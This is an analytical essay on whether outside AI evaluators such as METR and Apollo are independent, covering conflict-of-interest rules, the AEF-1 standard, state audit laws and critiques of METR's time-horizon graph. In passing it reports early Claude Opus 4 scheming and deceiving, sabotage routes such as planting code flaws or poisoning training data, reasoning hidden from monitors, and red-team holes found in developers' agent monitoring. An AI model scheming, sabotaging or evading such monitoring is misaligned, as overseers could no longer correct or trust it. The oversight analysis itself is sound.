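Apollo Research gave Anthropic harsher advice than METR has. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes how the company tested the model, Apollo found that an early version schemed and deceived at very high rates when deception would help it. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

Anthropic attributed the behaviour mainly to a fault that it said it had since corrected, and released a later version. Apollo conceded that the model's schemes would probably have failed in practice. This is evidence against the theory that Apollo goes easy on developers, but slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Apollo's advice concerned a version that Anthropic never sold, and Anthropic could present the episode as proof that its testing worked.

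Five months later METR reached a reassuring verdict on the released model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) had put the risk of sabotage at very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Coefficient Giving, co-wrote the report.

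In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was low. METR examined nine ways the model might set up a disaster, such as planting flaws in code or poisoning its successors' training data, and agreed with Anthropic about all of them. It had also asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model.

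METR's main reservation was about Anthropic's technical argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so any bad intentions would show up in the text it writes while thinking. METR replied that some misaligned reasoning might be simple enough to be "instinctual" and never appear in that text. It thought this was unlikely to matter for a model as limited as Opus 4, but the objection gets stronger as models improve.

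METR's first draft listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. METR says that Anthropic dealt with many of the problems, which is the purpose of a review. A sceptic could say that the numbers fell through bargaining. Outsiders can't compare the drafts to find out.

METR next reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and again accepted Anthropic's conclusion. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the report's February and March versions, so readers could see what had changed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the March version's evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

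The review METR published in May was much less polite. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the questions were too crude, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because other evidence had since appeared, including the results of its own tests.

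METR said both that the evidence was inadequate and that the risk was very low, which is perhaps the best sign that its judgement is independent. An evaluator biased towards alarm or towards the company could have reported only the finding that suited it.

METR has also tried to break developers' defences. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October it published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found new vulnerabilities. METR was therefore willing to embarrass both companies. We can't tell whether it tried equally hard with each, because two people worked on the OpenAI exercise and only one on Anthropic's.

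### Is the famous graph too steep?

METR's best-known finding is that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every seven months. This finding is alarming, and critics have attacked it more than anything else METR has published.

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then has each AI model attempt the same tasks many times. For each model it fits a curve relating the chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs:

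log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The number α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which equals 2^(α/β). METR then plots time horizons against the models' release dates.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the result is close to worthless. He has several complaints about the original set of 170 tasks:

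- METR found its human testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and ended up with about three successful attempts per task in the main part of the set.
- It paid them by the hour, so slow work earned more, although there were bonuses for speed.
- On a few problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside testers.
- About a third of the tasks in the collection from which METR drew most of its set had public solutions, which models may have memorized.
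- No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, which are closer to real work.

Most of these flaws would make AI look more capable than it is, so examining them is a fair test of the charge of exaggeration. The usual reply is that how fast time horizons grow matters more than how long they are. If METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are all five times too long, every model's time horizon is too long by the same factor, and the doubling time stays the same.

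Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven, because experts would save more time on long tasks than on short ones. He is right that this would flatten the line, but not by much. Six years of doubling every seven months makes about ten doublings. If the times are correct for the shortest tasks and five times too long for the longest, the error would explain 2.3 of those doublings, leaving about eight, and the true doubling time would be about nine months. Even an eighteenfold error, the worst in METR's small comparison, would only lengthen it to about a year, so AI would still be improving very quickly.

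METR has acknowledged considerable limits to its time-horizon estimates. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that people overstate the precision of the time-horizon graph and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't support. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. According to METR (2026), the author had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Time horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

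The same note describes two choices that made AI look less capable, the opposite of what an organization trying to exaggerate would have done. METR excluded people's failed attempts, though counting them would have made the tasks look longer. It also averaged the successful times using a method that gives figures about 20% lower than an ordinary average.

METR (2026) also tested how much its statistical choices affected its estimates. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%, but raised the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time by up to 100%. Leaving out the public tasks usually made little difference to the 50% figures, which partly answers Witkin's worry about memorized solutions, but it cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%.

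Outsiders can check this work because METR publishes its data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so part of the graph's growth was easier to achieve than it looks. Between about 30 minutes and 5 hours, difficulty rises steadily. The paper offers better estimates of the time horizons and does not challenge the exponential growth.

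*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes that METR's data establish an exponential trend. METR's line fits the data very closely, but the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so the fit can't rule out a later slowdown. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses more than 60,000 of METR's individual runs to argue that the time-horizon curves alone can't show how an agent's risk of failure changes as it works.

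Some critics think METR's method underrates AI. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models with the actual success rates of METR's human testers, who also fail at long tasks. This comparison produces the horizon in the title, which is about 840,000 years. If well-paid people could do twice as well on the longest tasks, the same calculation gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes. Nobody should take either number literally, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on a small group of human testers.

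In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she admitted in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that her forecasts already looked much too low. Someone who habitually exaggerated AI's progress would be more likely to forecast too high. The evidence is weak, though, because she based her forecast on the same METR graph she checked it against, and the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

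The graph's flaws are real, and its y-axis probably overstates what AI can do in ordinary jobs. But METR disclosed many of those flaws, and its choices don't consistently favour alarm. Witkin has a better case about publicity, since METR's original announcement referred to the length of tasks that AI "can complete", which sounds much more impressive than succeeding half the time at tidy software problems. His article also complicates the theory that METR's network depends on alarm. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published the article, so that network helped to publicize a fierce attack on a chart it favours.

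### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Research on scheming faces a different objection, which applies most to Apollo. In the 1970s several psychologists believed they had taught apes to use language. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of the projects, later studied the recordings and concluded that his chimpanzee, Nim, had mostly imitated his teachers.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that people who study scheming are making mistakes similar to those of the ape researchers, who they say attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. All twelve authors worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had hired Apollo to develop tests for deception and supports METR, so they were hardly hostile outsiders.

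A control helps testers tell scheming from clumsiness. Suppose a model switches off a monitor in 5 of 100 runs when the monitor stands in the way of a goal it was given, and in 4 of 100 runs when it has no such goal. Clumsiness is the better explanation, because the goal made little difference. A researcher who reports only the most sinister transcript from the first group will mislead readers, even though the transcript is accurate.

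Since the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, people can no longer say that agents misbehave only in contrived tests, because nobody wrote a script inviting those agents to do so. But the investigation also supports Summerfield and colleagues' advice to count behaviours rather than rely on anecdotes. METR and Redwood's investigators did this across about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, which a few chilling excerpts would have hidden.

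This was better science than collecting anecdotes, but it doesn't show that every earlier claim about scheming was right. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 depended on interpreting behaviour in extreme situations, where eager researchers are most likely to attribute a mind to the model.

### What ten findings can't settle

Sorting the main findings by direction gives an untidy picture.

| Finding | Alarming or reassuring? | Good or bad for the developer? |
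|---|---|---|
| METR: programmers slower with AI (2025) | Reassuring | Bad for sellers of coding tools |
| Epoch: o3 scores about 10% (2025) | Reassuring | Bad |
| Apollo: don't deploy early Opus 4 (2025) | Alarming | Bad |
| METR: low sabotage risk from Opus 4 (2025) | Reassuring | Good |
| METR: agrees on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 (2026) | Reassuring | Good |
| METR: low research risk, inadequate evidence (2026) | Reassuring | Mixed |
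| METR: holes in Anthropic's monitoring (2026) | Alarming | Bad |
| METR and Redwood: Hugging Face attack (2026) | Alarming | Bad |
| METR and Redwood: holes in OpenAI's monitoring (2026) | Alarming | Bad |
| METR: Anthropic about twice as fast (2026) | Alarming | Mixed |

Five of the ten findings are alarming and five are reassuring, but adding METR's graph or splitting a finding in two would change that balance. Ten findings are also too few for a statistical test to reliably detect a moderate lean. If an unbiased evaluator's findings were equally likely to be alarming or reassuring, at least nine of the ten would have to point the same way before we could reasonably rule out chance. An evaluator whose findings were alarming 70% of the time would produce a record that lopsided only about 15% of the time.

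There is no reason to expect an unbiased evaluator's findings to split evenly between alarm and reassurance. The reassuring findings are mostly about older models and the alarming ones mostly about newer ones. This could be because METR's staff have become more alarmist or because AI has become more dangerous, and the list of findings is not enough to tell which.

The missing findings are a bigger problem. In METR's study of four developers, any company could leave without a public announcement. During the November assessment, METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. The record contains no answer, good or bad, to a question that mattered a lot to anyone deciding whether to trust the company. METR also never asked to try Anthropic's unreleased models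 for that assessment, so it could not have found anything that only hands-on testing would reveal.

The list shows that METR doesn't always reach alarming conclusions and that neither METR nor Apollo always protects developers. It can't rule out a moderate bias, and it wouldn't reveal a bias in which questions the evaluators choose to study.

### A test that could work

Apollo and METR both assessed Claude Opus 4, but they looked at different versions and asked different questions, so comparing their verdicts would not measure bias. In a useful comparison, several teams with different funders would answer the same questions about the same version of a model, with equal time, tokens and access, and would submit their answers before seeing one another's. The teams could include METR, a commercial firm like Accenture, and a group of competent people who think the fears about AI are overblown.

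If the teams disagreed, we would know that something about the evaluator affected the answer, but not who was right. To find out, the organizers could plant a known number of faults in some of the monitoring systems or transcripts and leave others clean. An alarmist team would report many faults in the clean material, and an overly trusting team would miss many of the planted ones. The organizers could also test for favouritism by removing the developer's name from the transcripts. If a team judged Anthropic's model more gently only when it knew the model was Anthropic's, that would be fairly direct evidence of bias.

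For such a test to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points between two teams, each would have to judge about 400 separate transcripts, assuming they found faults in roughly half. This is feasible, since the Hugging Face investigators had three times as many. Money needn't be an obstacle either, because METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

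The teams would also need to choose some of their own questions, since a test with fixed questions can't detect bias in choosing them. The organizers could give each team the same budget, ask what it would investigate at a particular company, and compare the lists. The differences would show how much an evaluator's background determines what the public hears about.

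## How good are the conflict-of-interest rules evaluators set for themselves?

Until somebody runs a test like that, readers have to judge evaluators partly by their conflict-of-interest rules, which the evaluators mostly wrote themselves. These rules are fairly strict about payments and shares, which are easy to check, but much looser about past and future jobs, which may well tempt an evaluator more.

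### The house rules

METR relies mostly on a general principle. It promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. To decide what counts as a conflict, staff ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust the assessment materially less. This test can catch ties that no list would mention, such as a shared holiday house or an old feud. But METR's own staff judge how the outsider would react, and someone who has lunch with Anthropic employees every week may honestly believe that an outsider wouldn't mind.

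METR's rules on money leave less to judgement, since it takes no money from AI companies and no gifts from frontier developers' employees. It does use free tokens from the companies. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Beth Barnes once cited METR's openness to some individual donations as an example of how it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". To its credit, METR has since tightened the rule, though it could loosen it again without outside approval.

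Apollo Research has published four norms. It does not accept pay that depends on the result, or separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in an organization from evaluating it, and turns down work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The recusal norm is stricter than METR's principle, because Apollo can't keep a shareholder on the team and just disclose the shareholding. It is also narrower, since an Apollo employee whose brother ran a developer's safety team could evaluate that developer without breaking any of the four norms. Apollo says these are only some details of an internal policy, so it may also have a rule on family ties, but outsiders can't hold it to a rule they haven't seen.

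Epoch AI's *Funders* page covers clients and money but has no rule about staff who own shares in a developer or are married to someone who works there. This omission matters less for Epoch, which mostly publishes data, than for an organization that judges whether a company is safe, but Epoch's staff still decide how to grade companies' models.

Transluce, which assesses models for OpenAI and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, accepts money that METR refuses. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves. The policy allows Transluce to sell them evaluations or products if it discloses any paid evaluations, but Transluce says it hasn't done any. No funder may control what Transluce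 publishes or put an area of research off limits.

METR's rule would have cost Transluce 38% of its revenue. But Transluce's disclosure lets readers of its work on OpenAI see that employees of OpenAI's main rival gave about five times as much as OpenAI's own employees did, and decide whether that matters. METR gives its readers no such breakdown of its donors. An evaluator could adopt both METR's stricter rule and Transluce's more informative disclosure.

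### What AEF-1 requires

The Forum published AEF-1 on December 4, 2025, and Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. It runs to about 19 pages. Three of its requirements matter most here:

- **Control (2.2).** The developer of the system must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator.
- **Policy (2.3).** The evaluator must publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations.
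- **Disclosure (2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. More specific items cover equity stakes and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Of these, only the requirement on control rules out a tie altogether. Evaluators have a lot of freedom over what goes in their policies. METR and Transluce, for example, use the same standard but have opposite rules on employees' gifts. The item on employment is a question, and an evaluator that answered "yes" and explained why would seem to have met the disclosure requirement.

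The evaluator fills in the checklist itself and publishes it with the report. Direct questions make it harder to leave something out by accident, so this is stronger than it sounds. An evaluator that doesn't mention a colleague's second job may have forgotten about it, but a journalist can disprove a specific, published "no" if it is false.

Evaluators also helped write the standard they now apply to themselves. METR says it contributed to AEF-1, and Transluce founded the Forum. In medicine, by contrast, journal editors write the disclosure rules, and researchers must follow them to publish. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest, and that about a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work. The field is new, and AEF-1 has "minimum" in its title, so some gaps are to be expected. But people writing rules for themselves are likely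 to overlook conflicts they find normal, such as those created by changing jobs within a small community.

### The open letter

The Forum went further in September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks all frontier developers to bring in outside evaluators on five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts. Frontier developers must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
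2. **Differing viewpoints.** Each company uses several evaluators with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and its redaction process has a time limit.
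4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will continue even if they displease a company.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Over a hundred people had signed the letter when the Forum published it. The signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they evidently agree on how outsiders should inspect it. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could take over; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting such predictions; and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and works on present-day harms such as biased face recognition.

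Some evaluators could find the condition on independence hard to meet. If a developer that Apollo evaluates became a big customer for Watcher, Apollo's monitoring tool, Apollo would have "other significant commercial business" with that developer. Apollo's own norms don't forbid this. Transluce's policy also allows it to sell products to developers, though its chief executive signed the letter. Transluce had no revenue from such sales in 2025, so it hasn't had to choose between selling to developers and following the letter.

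The redaction clause is weaker than it looks. A lawyer could easily describe what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment as intellectual property. The time limit applies to redacting, so a company has to decide quickly what to redact but doesn't have to release the material later.

Only the condition on differing viewpoints does much to address shared beliefs. Apollo's norms don't treat it as a conflict of interest if an evaluator expects AI to kill everyone or thinks the subject is silly. Requiring people to declare their opinions as they do shareholdings would be strange. Hiring several evaluators who disagree with each other is a better answer, but it fails if the company chooses evaluators who all agree.

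### Five alleged gaps

After Bak-Coleman published his map of evaluators' ties, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. His second essay, published on December 3, 2026, compares the standard to Swiss cheese and illustrates its gaps with a story about the rag dolls Raggedy Ann and Andy. The dolls start an AI company and ask their father to invest. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, so he writes a favourable report and takes it. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

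AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts should still catch them, because having a sister who runs the company is clearly a relevant conflict. Bak-Coleman's case therefore depends on whether a general duty is enough. Specific questions probably work better, because people are bad at noticing their own conflicts, but his real examples give some support to both sides.

**Past and future jobs.** AEF-1 asks whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, as can someone with an unsigned job offer from the developer.

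In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR correctly answered "no" although a member of the team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, because the checklist had no place for such a conflict. METR disclosed the talks in the same report anyway, so the general duty, or METR's own policy, worked in this case. According to Bot Mutiny, the person received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the person's work.

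The stronger criticism is that disclosure and review were not enough. METR's team was small, so one member may have done a large part of the work. Reviewers can correct what a conflicted colleague wrote, but they will have trouble noticing questions the colleague left out.

The general duty worked less well in the case of Tom Cunningham, the former OpenAI employee who worked on METR's study of four developers. Bak-Coleman found that the study's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his recent employment at OpenAI. The study credits him under "Evaluations and infrastructure", so he may have had little say in its conclusions about OpenAI, but readers of the checklist couldn't know there was a possible conflict to ask about.

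Luke Hewitt's case is different because it concerns a particular model, GPT-4o. He consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety report on the model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. Persuasion and mental health are separate subjects, and Bak-Coleman doesn't show that the consulting affected anything. Still, an evaluator who has worked on a company's account of a model may be slower to question it.

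Scientific journals deal with this by setting a look-back period. PNAS counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The standard disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many medical journals use, covers the previous 36 months. Bak-Coleman says every conflict policy he has read includes some idea of recency, and he is right that AEF-1 should have one. Journals usually ask authors only to disclose these interests, so an evaluator could copy the rule without losing any staff, by adding a line of text per person. AEF-1 would also need a separate question about talks with prospective employers, since a look-back period covers only past jobs.

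AEF-1 forbids a developer from controlling an evaluator that is assessing it. Read literally, it would still let OpenAI control an evaluator of Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares OpenAI held in it. The open letter mostly closes this gap by saying that frontier developers in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators.

Bak-Coleman's example, Anthropic's April 2025 investment in Goodfire, doesn't quite fit because an investment isn't control, and he concedes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. OpenAI, which has the most to lose if a company part-owned by its rival treats it unfairly or is careless with its secrets, chose Goodfire more than a year after the investment became public.

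The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology offer a better model for evaluators' conflict-of-interest rules. They count a tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Under a similar rule for evaluators, a former OpenAI engineer could explain to colleagues how OpenAI's training runs work, then leave the room while they decide how risky the runs are. This would keep much of the expertise that defenders of the current arrangements worry about losing.

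AEF-1 is vague about ties to family, friends and colleagues, and METR's disclosures have been vague too. For example, the "strong social ties" that Gyges highlighted could belong to three people who never work on evaluations or to the whole team behind a report.

Coefficient Giving, the funder that critics accuse of holding this community together, has set a more demanding rule for its own staff. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it required staff who investigate grants to keep a list of family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might create a conflict, and to update it at least once a year. It also bars staff from trading in companies on a restricted list. An evaluator could keep a similar list private and publish only the totals, such as that two of the six people who assessed a company had a close friend there.

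**Future access.** Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't prevent an evaluator's hope of being invited back from influencing its evaluation. He is right, but it would be unfair to call this a loophole, because the developer grants the access and no rule for evaluators can change that. METR at least admits in its November report that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. The open letter asks companies not to retaliate, but the protections it spells out concern lawsuits and funding, and a company that doesn't renew an agreement can always say it wanted a different evaluator.

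AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold shares in AI companies without the evaluator disclosing it. This is probably his most important point after the one about jobs. Evaluators might reply that they can't disclose what they don't know, and most donors don't publish their portfolios. But an evaluator could require anyone who provides more than, say, 5% of its income to state whether shares in frontier developers make up a large part of their wealth. Epoch would have to ask only one donor.

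Bak-Coleman shows that an evaluator could follow AEF-1's specific items and still have serious conflicts, and he finds a few people whose ties the checklist should have covered. But he doesn't identify a finding that any of these ties changed, so his evidence doesn't support his conclusion that AEF-1 "paint[s] independence over what clearly captured evaluations".

### Eight months and a spouse's shares

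Suppose an evaluator hires a researcher who left Anthropic eight months ago and wants her to help assess Anthropic. She has sold her own shares, but her husband still has $500,000 worth.

| Rules | Her old job | Her husband's shares | Can she take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's policy | Depends on whether METR thinks a reasonable outsider would mind | Almost certainly fail the test, so METR must mitigate or disclose | Possibly |
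| Apollo's norms | Not covered | Covered if they count as her financial interest | No, if they do |
| AEF-1 | No specific question; covered only if the evaluator considers it relevant | A relevant conflict, so the evaluator must disclose it | Yes |

METR would have the most freedom. It could take her off the project, have a colleague review her work, or keep her on and tell readers about the stock. A sensible manager would take her off, since her household owns half a million dollars of Anthropic stock and METR could surely find someone who doesn't have that conflict. But the policy says "where possible", and a manager with a small team in a busy month might decide that replacing her wasn't possible.

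Suppose an evaluator left Anthropic eight months ago and her husband still owns shares in the company. Apollo would probably recuse her from evaluating Anthropic's models, since most couples share their money. But its norm applies to anyone "who is considered to have a financial interest" and doesn't specify who decides that or whether a spouse's shares count. If her husband sold the shares, she could start work on the evaluation the next day, and the norms wouldn't require Apollo to disclose that she used to work at Anthropic.

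She could take part under AEF-1 as long as the evaluator disclosed the shares. The truthful answer to the checklist's employment question would be "no". A journal with a 48-month look-back would ask her to disclose her old job for another 40 months.

The rules work less well if the evaluator moves her to a project at OpenAI. Her husband's Anthropic shares might gain from a report that damaged OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but Apollo's norm covers only a financial interest in the organization under evaluation. METR's test and AEF-1's general duty could both cover this conflict, but only if someone at the evaluator noticed the connection.

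The newsletter Transformer has clearer rules than METR for a similar problem, so a reader can more easily predict how it would handle this marriage. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly. The reporter can write about its competitors, but Transformer will always disclose the conflict in the article. Staff can't own AI-related funds or individual shares in companies they cover. METR does better on friendships, which Transformer doesn't disclose.

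All these rules treat the shares as the serious problem. If a harsh report knocked 2% off Anthropic's share price, the couple would lose $10,000. Suppose instead that they own no shares, but Anthropic is thinking of hiring her back at twice her salary. If she earns $243,560, as METR's best-paid employee did in 2024, she would earn that much more every year. In the first case, Anthropic's share price would have to fall by almost half for the couple to lose as much as one year of that raise. An evaluator can also influence her own job prospects far more easily than the share price of a company worth over a trillion dollars.

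An evaluator should therefore take her off the assessment when the job talks begin, whether or not she takes the job. The same should apply to anyone who owns shares in the developer or a direct competitor, and to anyone whose partner owns shares in or works at either. For a job she left eight months ago, disclosure and the cardiologists' rule against voting would probably be enough. These rules would sometimes leave a small evaluator without a good researcher for a few months, which is a serious loss when few people can do the work. But without them, readers must take her impartiality on trust, and they already had to take most of the best evidence in METR's November assessment on trust.

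## Which outside safeguards would make evaluators more independent?

An evaluator can change its own conflict-of-interest policy at any time, and the policy doesn't bind developers. Outside safeguards are rules that someone else enforces. Illinois and California passed some in 2026, but under those laws the developer still chooses the auditor and can pay it directly. Researchers have proposed much stronger safeguards, most of them meant to change that.

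### What Illinois and California now require

Illinois has gone furthest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a small sum for a company worth over a trillion dollars.

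The Act's independence clause bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the result. The auditor must also list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report. If Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, it couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor, although OpenAI could. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", but on a plain reading, the term doesn't cover a donor's shares, a friendship with the company's staff or the hope of getting next year's contract.

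The audit is also narrower than METR's reviews. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework for managing catastrophic risk, followed it and made the required disclosures. A company with a weak framework could still pass by following it.

California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, after it passed 39–0 in the Senate and 67–6 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The law requires a state agency to start designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies recognized by the state as competent to assess AI systems, and to have the criteria ready by 2028. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as the pay doesn't depend on the result. Apollo Research's own rule on payment is nearly identical.

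An IVO should also have "no operational or management dependence" on the company. This could be awkward for METR, because the agency will have to decide whether free tokens count as dependence.

No developer has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). The main incentive is legal, because a company sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence that it behaved well. A company that wants an audit mainly for this has a reason to look for a lenient auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and letting companies choose lenient auditors is one way that could happen.

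The second law, AB 1405, has the more detailed independence rules. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with California law. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars an auditor from taking a job if it has any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It adds some specific bans:

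- An auditor can't evaluate its own work. If Apollo sold its monitoring tool Watcher to a developer and helped to run it, Apollo probably couldn't audit that developer's monitoring.
- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the company while taking part in the audit. Under this rule, the member of METR's team who discussed a job with Anthropic during the November assessment would have had to end the talks or leave the team.
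- Nobody may audit work for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's code instead. AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct to the state, which could help when a manager softens a finding to keep a client.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
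| **Must a developer undergo an audit?** | Yes, yearly from 2028, above $500 million in revenue | No | No, but some auditors must register from 2029 |
| **Who chooses the auditor?** | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| **Can the developer pay?** | Yes, but not by result | Yes, at market rates and not by result | Yes, reasonable compensation |
| **What happens to the findings?** | The developer publishes a redacted report | No duty to publish | The auditor gives its report to the developer |

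Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both California laws, knows they leave the main problem in place. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), she says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit.

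### Paying through a pool

In a pooled scheme, developers pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. An evaluator that writes a harsh report about OpenAI then doesn't depend on OpenAI directly for payment. If the pool replaces donations, it also removes the problem of the donor's stake, at least for the work it funds.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 28, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them from industry fees and assign them to audits. The clearinghouse is partly meant to give new firms an income steady enough to enter the field, which now depends heavily on a few donors and developers. The day after the proposal was published, the White House Accord left companies free to choose their own evaluators.

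But developers would choose whether to pay the fee. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out, and one that had already joined could threaten to leave. The clearinghouse would then depend on the developers much as METR depended on the companies in its spring 2026 study, any of which could have withdrawn silently.

Under the design Kalkar and colleagues proposed in November 2026, the law would require companies to pay in advance. A fund administrator with its own governance would collect the money and hire the IVOs. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. The reserve would partly fund the kind of second opinion that readers of METR's redacted reports can't get now.

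Under one safeguard, evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of work, and couldn't earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The rule against paying more for failures is useful because most payment rules guard only against leniency.

The paper compares several existing arrangements. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, through an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million to cover six years. Trustees must agree before a board member's contract ends early, so Meta can't fire a critic on its own. But the trust needs periodic top-ups from Meta, so the board as a whole still depends on the company. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US government and carmakers, and uses separate committees to oversee its research and review the results.

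The paper's main American model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises auditors and is funded by compulsory fees from listed companies. It is a good precedent for the levy but a weaker one for the rest of the design, because the fees fund only the supervisor, and the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. A fund that also hired the auditors would go further than financial auditing does.

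Pooling would not fully address the concern that evaluators exaggerate. They would no longer need to please donors who fear AI, but they would have a reason to keep voters worried, because legislators might otherwise abolish the levy that funds them. Foundation for Freedom Online, which describes evaluation as a loop that turns fear into power, would probably see a permanent levy as the loop's final stage.

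### How big would the levy be?

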